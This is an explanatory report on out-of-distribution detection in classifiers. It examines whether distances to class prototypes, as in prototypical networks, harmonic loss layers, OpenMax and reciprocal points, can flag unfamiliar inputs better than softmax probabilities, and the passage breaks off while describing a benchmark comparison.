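# Can distance-to-prototype outputs tell overseers when a model is out of its depth?

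## What does it mean for a model to meet an unfamiliar input?

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of noticing when an input is unlike the data a machine-learning model learned from. If engineers train a neural network to label photographs as "cat" or "dog", and a user gives it a photograph of an airplane, it will still return one of those two labels, and a person who reads only the label won't see that anything is wrong. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the network may return the label with high confidence if the airplane happens to share whatever features separate cats from dogs.

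This also happens outside toy examples. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes a food classifier that receives a user's selfie. It also describes a driving system that meets an object absent from its training and should hand control back to the driver. One proposed remedy is to measure how far each input is from the kinds of things the model learned, and to alert a person when the distance is large.

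### From picture to probability

A classifier works in stages. Most of the network turns the pixels into a *representation* (many papers say *features*), which is a long vector of numbers. The output layer turns that vector into one raw score per class, called a *logit*. The softmax function then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The softmax denominator sums over only the known classes, so the probabilities for "cat" and "dog" must add up to one whatever the picture shows. With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits. Logits of 6 for cat and 2 for dog give "cat" a probability of 98%, and so do logits of −6 and −10. A softmax probability of 98% for "cat" therefore means that the model scored "cat" well above "dog", and the picture may show neither.

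Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that a very common type of network almost always becomes nearly certain when inputs are far enough from the training data, rather than drifting towards fifty-fifty. A ReLU is a unit that passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. A classifier built from such units divides the space of possible inputs into regions, and its logits change linearly within each one. If an input moves away from the training data in a straight line, it eventually enters a region it never leaves. From there the gaps between logits almost always keep growing, and softmax turns a growing gap into near certainty. Pixel values have limits, so a photograph can't move infinitely far, but the result removes any general reason to expect low confidence on strange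 inputs.

### What counts as unfamiliar

An input is *unfamiliar*, or *out-of-distribution*, only relative to some reference data. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found that earlier papers had not formally defined the term, and they supplied a definition in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark of about forty detection methods. Roughly, a source of inputs is out-of-distribution if the inputs it produces with substantial probability have almost no probability in the reference data. A photograph of a car is unfamiliar to an animal classifier because the classifier's reference data contain no cars labelled "car", though the same photograph would be familiar to a model of street traffic.

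Inputs can depart from the reference data through *semantic shift*, where a new class appears, or *covariate shift*, where a known class looks different. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) illustrates semantic shift with a fox shown to a dog-and-cat classifier, and covariate shift with a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. Formally, covariate shift changes $p(x)$ but not $p(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is the input and $y$ is its label. Tamang and colleagues define semantic shift as a change in $p(y \mid x)$, while Yang and colleagues define it as a change in $p(y)$, but both intend it to cover new classes that were absent from training.

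Whether a detector should flag the dog in the raincoat depends on what the model is for. Zhang and colleagues think it should not, at least for ordinary image classification, because a blurry dog is still a dog and an ideal system would label it correctly. Yang and colleagues mostly agree but make an exception for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where developers may want a model to refuse anything that deviates from its training data. Two detectors designed to treat such images differently are therefore not directly comparable.

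Researchers also sort unfamiliar inputs into *near* ones, which resemble the familiar data, and *far* ones, which clearly do not. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Zhang and colleagues count photographs of other objects as near, and handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenery as far. ImageNet's thousand classes are so varied that nobody could say which outside datasets were close in meaning, so their benchmark sorts those datasets by how difficult they are for existing detectors. "Near" on ImageNet therefore partly means "hard", and citing the low scores on that group as proof that resemblance causes the difficulty would be circular.

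*Open-set recognition* means correctly classifying inputs from known classes while rejecting inputs from classes absent in training. Yang and colleagues regard it as essentially the same problem as out-of-distribution detection, but with different experimental conventions. Open-set researchers usually split one dataset by class, for example training on six of the ten handwritten digits and testing on all ten. Out-of-distribution researchers add a second dataset for testing.

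### Unfamiliar, unsure and wrong

Three questions are easy to run together. Is the input unfamiliar? Is the model unsure which label fits? Is the answer wrong?

The airplane is unfamiliar, but an input can be ambiguous without being unfamiliar. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) gives the example of a handwritten digit halfway between a 1 and a 7. That digit may come from the same source as the training data, which would make it familiar, yet a good model should divide its probability between the two labels. Calling a model "unsure" means only that it spreads its probability over several labels.

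To distinguish ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, added deliberately ambiguous digits to an ordinary set, trained networks on the mixture, and tested them on pictures of clothing as well as digits. Softmax entropy, which measures how evenly the probability spreads, was high on the ambiguous digits, as it should be. On the clothing it was arbitrary, and the same unfamiliar input could get low entropy from one network and high entropy from another trained on the same data.

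The probability rule $p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$ shows why. A classifier estimates the second factor, the chance of each label given the input, but whether the input belongs to the domain depends on the first. In *Position*, Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026) argue that no treatment of uncertainty is complete without that first factor. They trained five networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them together on a mixture of four-fifths CIFAR-10 pictures and one-fifth house numbers. The house numbers gathered at the uncertain end of the ranking, but so did many valid but difficult CIFAR-10 pictures, so any cut-off that removed the house numbers would also have removed many of those pictures. Disagreement among the five networks, which many researchers take as the proper sign of unfamiliarity, was not systematically higher on the house numbers.

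An unfamiliar input guarantees a wrong answer only when it belongs to a class the model has no label for. A cat-and-dog classifier shown a frog must be wrong, because "frog" is not one of its labels. A model can still answer other unfamiliar inputs correctly, as Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) show in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* by brightening CIFAR-10 test pictures. Their network labelled 93.7% of the originals correctly. At a brightness factor of 2 it still got 80.4% right, at 3 it got 55.2%, and at 4 it got 37.9%. A detector that rejects every picture at factor 2 therefore discards about four right answers for each wrong one. The network was also wrong on 6.3% of the untouched originals, and a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would accept all of those.

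Guérin and colleagues conclude that safety monitors should be tested directly on whether they catch the model's errors. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, use separate monitors for unfamiliar inputs and for model errors, and apply the scheme to software that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Having separate monitors seems better for an overseer. Errors do the damage, but an unfamiliar input and a doubtful answer call for different responses, such as collecting new training data for the first and getting a second opinion on the second.

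When a question has several legitimate answers, a language model spreads its probability across them. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes how the usual error predictors wrongly treat this spread as a sign of a likely mistake.

### Why use a prototype?

A *prototype* is a point in representation space that stands for one class. In the simplest version, the cat prototype is the average of the representations of all the training examples of cats. A *distance-based output layer* scores each class by how close the input's representation is to that class's prototype.

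Suppose a photograph of a cat lies at distance 1 from the cat prototype and 9 from the dog prototype, while a photograph of an airplane lies at 11 and 12. If those distances are converted into probabilities, the airplane is classified as a cat, with considerable uncertainty. The distances themselves show that it is far from both classes. They don't have to add up to a fixed total, so they can all be large at once. The hope is that large distances to every prototype can serve as an answer of "none of these", which probabilities over "cat" and "dog" cannot express.

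The hope depends on the network placing the airplane's representation far from those of the cats and dogs. Li and colleagues object that training a network only to separate two classes does not require it to learn what distinguishes both from everything else. Distances can also fail to separate unfamiliar inputs from ambiguous ones. Mukhoti and colleagues describe an earlier distance-based design in which an ambiguous input lands between two centres. The score falls exponentially with distance, so the input looks far from both, much as an unfamiliar one would.

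### Ten inputs and a threshold

Any such detector produces a score, and someone has to choose a *threshold* above which the detector flags an input. In the invented figures below, the score is the distance to the nearest prototype, so a higher score means a less familiar input.

| Input | Familiar? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Cat on a lawn | yes | 1 |
| Dog running | yes | 2 |
| Cat asleep | yes | 3 |
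| Dog on a beach | yes | 4 |
| Fox | no | 5 |
| Cat in a box | yes | 6 |
| Wolf | no | 8 |
| Dog half hidden by a sofa | yes | 9 |
| Airplane | no | 11 |
| Teapot | no | 12 |

If the detector flags everything above 7, it catches the wolf, the airplane and the teapot but misses the fox, so its miss rate is one in four. It also flags the dog behind the sofa, so its *false-alarm rate*, the share of familiar, acceptable inputs that it flags, is one in six.

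*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one, with ties counted as half. The table has 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of an unfamiliar and a familiar picture. The fox scores higher than four of the six familiar pictures, the wolf higher than five, and the airplane and teapot higher than all six, so the AUROC is 21/24, or 0.875. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

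The *miss rate at 95% acceptance* is the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of familiar inputs pass. With only six familiar pictures, all six have to pass, so the threshold rises to 9. The fox and the wolf score below it, so they pass too, and the miss rate is 50%. Papers usually call this FPR95, for "false positive rate". *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) uses the same rule, with the threshold at the 95th percentile of familiar scores.

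Other papers use the same name for something else. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) counts familiar inputs as the "positives", so a false positive is an unfamiliar input that the detector accepted. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error, sets its threshold to catch 95% of the anomalies, and a false positive there is a normal input that the detector flags. Under that second rule, the threshold for the table must drop low enough to catch the fox, which also flags the cat in the box and the dog behind the sofa. The "false positive rate" then becomes two in six, or 33%, even though the ten scores are the same.

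Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, warn that figures measure different things depending on whether familiar or unfamiliar inputs are treated as the positive class. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) notes that papers cite one another while switching between these conventions without saying so. From here on, "miss" means an unfamiliar input that the detector accepted and "false alarm" means a familiar one that it flagged, whatever terms the original paper used. AUROC is the same under both conventions, provided the score is reversed when the positive class is swapped.

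AUROC can overstate how well a detector will work in practice, though. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested ODIN, a refined softmax-based detector, on a network trained on CIFAR-10, using a single threshold that accepted 95% of familiar pictures. ODIN missed 4% of the pictures from one unfamiliar dataset, 11% from a second, and 51% from a third, which contained house numbers. Yet the AUROC on the house numbers was 0.90, and they belong to the supposedly easy far group. An overseer has to fix a threshold before knowing which unfamiliar inputs will arrive, so can't adjust it to suit each dataset as a benchmark can.

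### The largest softmax probability as a baseline

The simplest detector needs no prototypes. It flags an input when the model's largest softmax probability is low. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it as a baseline for later work in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, and it worked better than the argument about softmax would suggest. Their digit classifier gave random noise an average confidence of 91%, which alone would not reveal that the input was unfamiliar. But real digits tended to score even higher, so comparing scores still helped separate digits from noise, with an AUROC of 0.90. The detector did much worse when the unfamiliar inputs were close to the familiar ones. For a grammar tagger trained on newspaper text and tested on blog posts, the AUROC was 0.61.

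Hendrycks and Gimpel also used the same score to separate right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.93 on CIFAR-10. Using one score for both tasks is convenient, but a reviewer can't tell from it whether a flagged input is unfamiliar or just hard.

In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the baseline reached an AUROC of 0.88 on near inputs and 0.91 on far ones for CIFAR-10, and 0.76 and 0.85 for ImageNet. No method in the benchmark was best on every dataset. Li and colleagues found worse performance across 14 ImageNet models. With thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images, this baseline and three other detectors based on logits also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones. When they replaced the ordinary familiar images with ones that human annotators had given several labels, such as a scene with two objects, the AUROC against one set of unfamiliar images was only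 about 0.6. Those scenes come from the familiar data, and the model is right to divide its probability between the objects in them.

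## How does a distance-based output layer work?

An ordinary output layer scores a class by multiplying each number in the representation by a learned weight and adding up the results. A distance-based output layer instead starts from the distances between the representation and the prototypes. It then converts these distances into probabilities, and the formula it uses largely determines whether the output shows that an input is unusual.

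The same picture, network and prototypes can give very different probabilities, depending on how the layer converts distances into probabilities. The airplane in the cat-and-dog example lay at distance 11 from the cat prototype and 12 from the dog prototype. A softmax over minus the distances gives "cat" a probability of 73%. If the layer squares the distances first, "cat" gets more than 99.99999%. If it makes each probability proportional to one over the squared distance, "cat" gets 54%.

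### Prototypical networks

*Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (Snell, Swersky and Zemel, 2017) describes a classifier designed to learn a new class from a handful of labelled examples. Retraining a whole network on five pictures would make it overfit badly. Instead, the network turns each picture into a representation and uses the average of the five representations as the prototype of the new class. The average is a natural choice because it is the point with the smallest total squared distance to the representations.

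To classify another picture with representation $h$, the model takes a softmax over the negative squared distances to the prototypes $c_k$:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{-\lVert h-c_k\rVert^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\lVert h-c_j\rVert^2}}$$

Training repeatedly imitates this situation. Each round picks some classes at random, averages a few examples of each into a prototype, and adjusts the network so that other examples of those classes get a high probability for the right label. The prototypes have no weights of their own, so training moves them only by changing the network that produces the representations.

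The method worked well for its purpose, which was to sort pictures into classes the model had never trained on. In tests on small colour photographs with five such classes, it classified 49.4% correctly when given one labelled example per class and 68.2% when given five. The best earlier results that Snell and colleagues list were 43.6% and 60.6%, and guessing would give 20%. But the model had labelled examples of every new class, and every test picture belonged to one of the five, so it never had to identify a picture that belonged to none of them.

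### What the softmax cancels

Expanding the squared distance gives three terms:

$$-\lVert h-c_k\rVert^2 = -\lVert h\rVert^2 + 2\,c_k\cdot h - \lVert c_k\rVert^2$$

The term $-\lVert h\rVert^2$ is the same for every class. In the softmax, the factor $e^{-\lVert h\rVert^2}$ appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. This leaves an ordinary linear output layer with weights $2c_k$ and biases $-\lVert c_k\rVert^2$.

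Snell and colleagues point this out and don't regard it as a weakness, since the network in front of the output layer can learn whatever non-linear structure the task needs. They seem to be right about choosing among known classes. But losing $\lVert h\rVert^2$ to cancellation is a serious problem for noticing unfamiliar inputs, because it is the term that grows when a representation moves away from all the prototypes at once.

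The gap between the logits of two classes $a$ and $b$ shows what happens far away:

$$2\,(c_a-c_b)\cdot h - \lVert c_a\rVert^2 + \lVert c_b\rVert^2$$

If $h$ moves outwards in a straight line, this gap changes at a constant rate. In almost every direction, one class's lead keeps growing and its probability approaches 1. Hein and colleagues proved the same behaviour for ordinary ReLU classifiers, so replacing dot products with squared distances has not removed it. The exception is a line at right angles to $c_a-c_b$, along which the gap and the relative odds of the two classes stay constant.

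The loss also has a statistical interpretation. Suppose the representations of each class follow a round Gaussian distribution centred on its prototype, with the same spread for every class, and the classes are equally common. Then $e^{-\lVert h-c_k\rVert^2}$ is proportional to the density of class $k$ near $h$, and the softmax gives the probability that $h$ came from class $k$, assuming that it came from one of the known classes. The denominator adds up the densities of all the classes, so it estimates how common such a representation is overall, which is the factor $p(x)$ that a classifier normally lacks. The layer computes this sum (minus its logarithm is the energy score of the distance logits), but the softmax then divides by it to produce the class probabilities, which removes it from the output.

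### The harmonic layer

Baek, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models*, proposed a different conversion. Their harmonic layer computes the plain distance $d_k=\lVert h-w_k\rVert$ to each prototype $w_k$ and sets

$$p_k = \frac{1/d_k^{\,n}}{\sum_j 1/d_j^{\,n}}$$

where the exponent $n$ is a number the developer chooses. Training minimises $-\log p$ for the right class, as usual. The prototypes here are learned weights, which training adjusts together with the rest of the network. In a language model, each token in the vocabulary has one.

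Only the ratios between distances matter in this formula, and those ratios approach 1 as the input moves far from the prototypes. By the triangle inequality, the distances from an input to two prototypes can't differ by more than the distance between the prototypes. If the prototypes are 2 apart and the input is 1,000 away from the nearer one, the two distances differ by at most 0.2%. Raising a ratio that close to 1 to a modest power leaves it close to 1. With $K$ classes, every probability therefore approaches $1/K$, which is what one would want from a model that is out of its depth.

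Baek and colleagues, though, wanted representations that people can interpret and models that generalise from less data. They used two toy cases to motivate the layer.

In one example, the representations (1, 1) and (−1, −1) belong to two different classes. An ordinary layer with weights $(a,a)$ and $(-a,-a)$ gives the right class a probability of $1/(1+e^{-4a})$. That is below 1 for every finite $a$, so training keeps enlarging the weights. The harmonic layer can put its prototypes exactly on the two points. Each point is then at zero distance from its own prototype, so the right class gets a probability of 1 and the weights stop growing.

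The other toy case has five points, each its own class, with one at the origin and the others at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The harmonic layer learned all five and placed a prototype on each. The ordinary layer failed on the middle point because, according to Baek and colleagues, no straight line separates it from the other four.

This seems to give the harmonic formula too much credit. The ordinary layer in the comparison has no biases, so every logit at the origin is zero and each class gets 20% there, whatever the weights are. A linear layer with biases can classify all five points correctly. For example, a squared-distance softmax with its prototypes on the five points is equivalent to a linear layer with a bias of 0 for the middle class and −1 for the others, and it picks the right class at every point. So the five points show an advantage of prototypes over a layer without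 biases, and a squared-distance softmax has that advantage too.

The larger experiments suggest that the harmonic layer reduces accuracy little or not at all. On handwritten digits, a single harmonic layer was 92.49% accurate, compared with 92.50% for an ordinary layer, and its learned prototypes looked like average images of the digits. On ImageNet, Baek and colleagues measured 75.1% accuracy for the harmonic version and 74.2% for their own ordinary version. They also trained two small GPT-2-style language models, and the harmonic model ended with a slightly lower validation loss than the ordinary one (3.146 compared with 3.159).

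The harmonic layer may also make the distances more meaningful. With the squared-distance softmax and fixed prototypes, the loss does not change when a representation shifts at right angles to all the lines joining the prototypes, so familiar inputs can end up far from their own prototype. The harmonic loss, however, keeps falling as the distance to the correct prototype shrinks, so training moves familiar inputs closer to it. Baek and colleagues also prove that each trained prototype is a weighted average of its own class's examples, but their proof treats the influence of the other classes as negligible.

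### Choosing the exponent

Baek and colleagues suggest an exponent $n$ of about $\sqrt{D}$, where $D$ is the number of dimensions the data occupy. For language models, they approximate $D$ by the length of the representation, which is 768 in their GPT-2 experiment, so $n\approx 28$. In the later journal version, $n$ also depends on the smaller of the representation's length and the number of dimensions the data occupy.

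The exponent needs to be large because distances tend to be similar in high dimensions. Among random points from a Gaussian distribution in $D$ dimensions, squared distances typically vary around their average by a fraction of about $1/\sqrt{D}$, or roughly 4% when $D$ is 768. With an exponent of 1, a token whose prototype was 4% closer than another's would be only about 4% more probable, so the model could hardly separate likely tokens from unlikely ones. With an exponent of 28, the closer token would be nearly three times as probable.

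For small tasks, such as completing a parallelogram on a grid, they used $n=1$. Trying every exponent from 1 to 10 made little difference to how neatly the model laid out the grid. They chose and judged the exponent by how well models trained and how orderly their representations were. A simple example shows that the exponent also has a large effect on how models respond to unfamiliar inputs.

### Two prototypes on a line

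Suppose the representation is a single number and two classes have prototypes at −1 and +1. The table gives the probability of the class at +1 for inputs at four positions. The example is new to this report, and its figures are calculated from the formulas of Snell and colleagues and Baek and colleagues, with a softmax over plain distances added for comparison.

| Position | Distance to nearest prototype | Softmax, squared distance | Softmax, plain distance | Harmonic, n = 2 | Harmonic, n = 28 |
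|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.961 | 0.832 | 0.988 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 9 | 1.000 | 0.881 | 0.599 | 0.996 |
| 100 | 99 | 1.000 | 0.881 | 0.510 | 0.636 |

The input at 0.8 is close to the prototype at +1 and clearly belongs to that class. The input at 10 is nine units from that prototype, although the two prototypes are only two units apart. Yet the squared-distance softmax gives the +1 class a higher probability at 10 than at 0.8. The distances from 10 to the prototypes are 9 and 11, so their squares differ by 40 and the other class gets a probability of about $e^{-40}$. The harmonic layer with $n=2$ normalizes $1/81$ and $1/121$ instead, which gives the +1 class a probability of 0.599.

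With a softmax over plain distances, confidence stays at 0.881 for every input beyond +1, because the distances to the two prototypes always differ by exactly 2 there. Moving further out neither raises it towards certainty nor returns it to fifty-fifty, and the remote inputs still get more confidence than the one at 0.8.

With $n=28$, the harmonic layer's confidence is still 0.996 at position 10 and 0.636 at position 100. It stays above 90% until about position 25.5, whereas with $n=2$ it falls below 90% just past position 2. Far from the prototypes, the log-odds between two classes are roughly $n$ times the difference between the distances, divided by the distance, so the distance at which confidence drops enough to serve as a warning grows roughly in proportion to $n$. In many dimensions, the model needs a large exponent to separate its classes, but a large exponent also keeps confidence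 high farther from the prototypes.

A line with two prototypes is much simpler than a model with 768 dimensions and a whole vocabulary, so 25.5 is not a prediction for GPT-2. Models of that type also rescale the representation just before the output layer, which limits how far out it can go. The representation of an unfamiliar input might therefore never get far enough away for the probability to drop, which could make the probability a worse guide for overseers who rely on it.

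With a second dimension, an input can move far from both prototypes without changing the squared-distance softmax. If the prototypes are at (−1, 0) and (1, 0) and the input moves from (0.8, 0) to (0.8, 100), the squared distance to each prototype grows by exactly 10,000, and the softmax still gives 0.961. Both harmonic versions drop to about 0.50.

### Why the distance has to be reported too

Even with a small exponent, a reviewer who sees only the harmonic probability can't tell an ambiguous input from one that is nothing like either class. An input at position 0, midway between the prototypes, gets 0.500, and an input at position 100, far from both, gets 0.510. The distance to the nearest prototype does distinguish them, since it is 1 for the first input and 99 for the second.

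Any system that uses such a layer to warn people should therefore report the raw distance to the nearest prototype beside the probability. This takes almost no extra computation. A harmonic layer already computes the distances. If a developer has simplified a squared-distance softmax into its linear form, subtracting a class's logit from $\lVert h\rVert^2$ gives the squared distance to that class's prototype.

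Distances have no natural unit. If a network multiplied all its representations and prototypes by ten, every distance would become ten times larger but the harmonic probabilities would stay the same. A distance of 7 might therefore be ordinary for one model and extreme for another. It would help a reviewer more to know how the distance compares with those of familiar inputs that the model did not train on, for example that it is larger than 99% of them.

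The DUQ network instead scores each class by its own distance alone, without normalizing across classes, so the scores for all classes can be low at once.

### What cosine distance leaves out

Some prototype layers measure only the angle between the representation and the prototype. The cosine distance is

$$1-\frac{h\cdot w_k}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert w_k\rVert}$$

and dividing by $\lVert h\rVert$ removes the length of the representation before the layer compares anything. On the line above, positions 0.8, 10 and 100 all have a cosine distance of exactly 0 to the prototype at +1. A representation of almost no length, in which the network has found hardly any of the features it looks for, also counts as a perfect match if it points the right way. No choice of exponent can bring that information back. A developer who wants it has to record the length of the representation separately.

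Developers may still prefer cosine for reasons unrelated to unfamiliar inputs. In *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers*, Miller-Golub, Coil and colleagues (2026) replaced the Euclidean distance in the harmonic layer with cosine and a range of other distances, and they recommend cosine as the best all-round choice. In one comparison, a ResNet-50 image classifier reached 92.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with cosine, 91.9% with Euclidean distance and 84.3% with an ordinary layer. But over 16 combinations of dataset and network, cosine's median advantage over Euclidean distance was only 0.16 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. In few-shot classification, Snell and colleagues found Euclidean distance substantially more accurate than cosine. Accuracy alone therefore looks like a weak reason to choose cosine, and an overseer has a reason to keep the vector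 length that cosine discards.

Angles can still reveal an unfamiliar input that points in an unusual direction. *VOLTA* (2026) describes a classifier whose uncertainty score depends on the largest cosine similarity to any prototype, and it includes a theorem that this score separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. The theorem assumes that the representations of unfamiliar inputs keep a minimum gap from the prototypes, and it guarantees a perfect AUROC only in the limit where that gap is as wide as possible and familiar inputs cluster tightly. It does not show whether a trained network leaves such a gap, which an overseer needs to know.

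### Did anyone test these layers on unfamiliar inputs?

Neither harmonic-loss paper tested whether the drift towards uniform probabilities, which follows from the harmonic formula, helps a real model reject unfamiliar inputs. Baek and colleagues measured accuracy, how much data the models needed, how long generalisation lagged behind memorisation, and how orderly the representations were. Miller-Golub and colleagues measured accuracy, the structure of the representations, training stability and carbon emissions.

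The label "harmonic" can also refer to more than one formula. The main text of Miller-Golub and colleagues defines the layer with inverse powers of distance, and the appendix sets the exponent to 1. But the appendix also describes language-model heads that output negative distances as logits and pass them to a softmax. With Euclidean distance, these heads match the plain-distance column of the table, where confidence levels off and never returns to fifty-fifty. Anyone relying on such a layer for warnings would have to check the code to see which formula it uses.

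*Enclosing Prototypical Variational Autoencoder for Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Orglmeister, Bochinski and colleagues, 2025) reports results on unfamiliar inputs for a related design, a classifier for uses such as interpreting camera images from a commuter train. The network compresses each picture into a representation, classifies it by its distance to one prototype per class, and also tries to reconstruct the picture. With the paper's settings, the logit of a class is minus a quarter of the squared distance to its prototype, so the cancellation applies to this model too, and its probability should be useless far from all the prototypes.

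Yet Orglmeister and colleagues found that the largest probability was a better sign of unfamiliarity than the distance to the nearest prototype. They also got better results than with that distance by using a ratio, which divides the distance to the predicted class's prototype by the sum of the distances to all prototypes. On the line above, the ratio is 0.10 at position 0.8, 0.50 at position 0 and 0.45 at position 10, so it rises both between the prototypes and far beyond them. When they combined each score with the reconstruction error on the railway images, the probability gave an AUROC of 0.888 and the ratio gave 0.879.

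Their suggested explanation is that unfamiliar inputs tend to land between the known classes. When they gave pictures from CIFAR-100 to a model trained on CIFAR-10, most of the pictures appeared between the prototypes in a plot. The plot reduces many dimensions to two, which can distort distances, so it is weak evidence of where the pictures lay. But if the explanation is right, many unfamiliar inputs resemble position 0 more than position 100. The model splits their probability between classes, but they may be no farther from the nearest prototype than a familiar input at the edge of a widely spread class. A reviewer who saw only the distance would miss those inputs, so reviewers also need the probability.

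## How well do prototype distances reject unknown classes?

Researchers were using distances to reject unknown classes, and measuring how well this worked, years before anyone proposed the harmonic layer. Published AUROCs had been rising, but in *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) found that an ordinary classifier did about as well as a leading distance-based method when both were trained equally carefully. Later results are mixed. Distances sometimes clearly beat softmax probabilities, but other simple scores sometimes do too, and all of them struggle when an unknown class closely resembles a known one.

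### OpenMax

*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) introduces OpenMax, a replacement for the softmax function in a trained network. OpenMax adds an "unknown" output whose probability depends on distance.

OpenMax measures distances between whole sets of logits. A picture of a hammerhead shark usually gets high logits for other sharks and for whales, and low ones for baseballs. For each class, OpenMax averages the logits of the training pictures that the network classified correctly and uses this average as the prototype.

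The method then estimates how large a distance is unusual for each class. Bendale and Boult take the 20 training pictures farthest from the class average and fit a Weibull distribution, a standard curve for extreme values, to those 20 distances. The fitted curve gives a number $F(d)$ that is near 0 for ordinary distances and near 1 for distances beyond almost all of the class's training pictures. Each class gets its own curve because some classes are more spread out than others.

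For a new picture, OpenMax takes the $\alpha$ highest logits (ten in their experiments) and removes part of each. If $v_i$ is the $i$-th highest logit and $d_i$ is the distance to that class's average, the new logits are

$$\hat v_i = v_i\left(1-\frac{\alpha-i}{\alpha}\,F_i(d_i)\right), \qquad \hat v_{\text{unknown}}=\sum_i (v_i-\hat v_i)$$

and a softmax over all of them gives the probabilities. (The algorithm printed in the paper has the Weibull term the wrong way round, so that distant pictures would lose less. The formula here follows the paper's description in words.)

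Suppose the two highest logits are 10 and 4, and ignore the other classes. Softmax gives the first class a probability of 99.8%. If $F$ is 0.05 for both classes, OpenMax moves only 0.61 from their logits to the "unknown" logit, and the first class still gets over 99%. If $F$ is 0.9 for both, OpenMax moves 10.98, and "unknown" gets over 99.9%.

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on an early ImageNet classifier using 80,000 pictures. Of these, 50,000 showed known classes, 15,000 came from categories that ImageNet had dropped, and 15,000 were "fooling" images, which people can't recognise but networks label confidently. OpenMax handled 3,450 more pictures (about 4% of the total) correctly than softmax with its best threshold. OpenMax did especially well on the fooling images, so its gain on real unknown classes alone is unclear.

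They also found that OpenMax is unlikely to reject an unknown class that is only a slight variant of a known one. For example, a new species of shark produces much the same logits as a familiar shark. OpenMax also often rejected pictures of known classes that the network had mislabelled, such as one containing both a lizard and a jeep. Catching those errors is useful, but a reviewer who took "unknown" literally would wrongly assume the picture showed a new class.

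### Convolutional prototype learning

Convolutional prototype learning trains the network and the prototypes together, and its loss includes a penalty for the distance between each training example and its own class's prototype. This penalty keeps familiar inputs close to their class's prototype, which a squared-distance softmax alone does not do.

Later designs fix the prototypes in advance, all equally far apart, and train the network to gather each class around its own. Sharma and Mourya (2026), in *Beyond the Simplex*, analyse the score that such designs use to reject inputs:

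$$U=\frac{\text{distance to the nearest prototype}}{\text{average distance to the other prototypes}}$$

The detector accepts an input if $U$ is at most some threshold $\theta$. Sharma and Mourya prove that every accepted input lies within a distance $\theta A/(1-\theta)$ of its nearest prototype, where $A$ is the average distance from that prototype to the others. With $\theta=0.5$, the detector rejects any input farther than $A$ from its nearest prototype. A squared-distance softmax does not guarantee such a bound.

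The proof doesn't show where a network will place unknown classes, though. Sharma and Mourya also derive a limit on the share of unknown inputs that the detector accepts, which shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. But they assume that the representations of unknown inputs point in all directions about equally. If a network has learned to recognise wheels and windows in cars, its representation of an unknown kind of truck probably won't point in a random direction.

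In Sharma and Mourya's experiments on CIFAR and medical images, the ratio was usually worse at rejecting unknown classes than scores based on logits or on the distance to individual training examples. They therefore present the geometry as a tool for analysis and for training representations, and don't claim that it makes the best detector.

### Reciprocal points

*Learning Open Set Network with Discriminative Reciprocal Points* (2020) introduced reciprocal points, each of which represents everything outside one class. A cat-and-dog classifier has one point for "not cat" and another for "not dog", and it gives the label "cat" a higher probability the farther a picture lies from the "not cat" point. *Adversarial Reciprocal Points Learning for Open Set Recognition* (2021), or ARPL, added a margin that limits how much space the method leaves open to unknown classes.

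ARPL's familiarity score is the largest distance from the input to any reciprocal point, where each distance is the sum of a Euclidean and a cosine distance. A cat should lie far from "not cat" and score high, while an airplane should lie fairly close to both reciprocal points and score low. A stronger version also generates confusing examples during training and encourages the network to place them equally far from all the reciprocal points.

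A large distance from a reciprocal point is therefore evidence that an input is familiar, the opposite of what it means for an ordinary prototype. Rejecting unknown classes this way depends on their landing near the reciprocal points. An input far from everything would also be far from the "not cat" point, and could be mistaken for a very familiar cat.

### Giving the ordinary classifier the same training

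Most earlier papers compared their methods with the same published softmax baseline. Vaze and colleagues found that its figures came from networks trained for only 30 passes through the data, which made the baseline look much weaker than it was.

The evaluation began with the standard open-set tests. For handwritten digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10, a network trains on six classes, and the other four serve as unknowns. Two more tests use four CIFAR-10 classes as known and CIFAR-100 classes as unknown, 10 in one test and 50 in the other. The hardest test, TinyImageNet, has 20 known classes and 180 unknown ones. Each test uses five splits of the classes.

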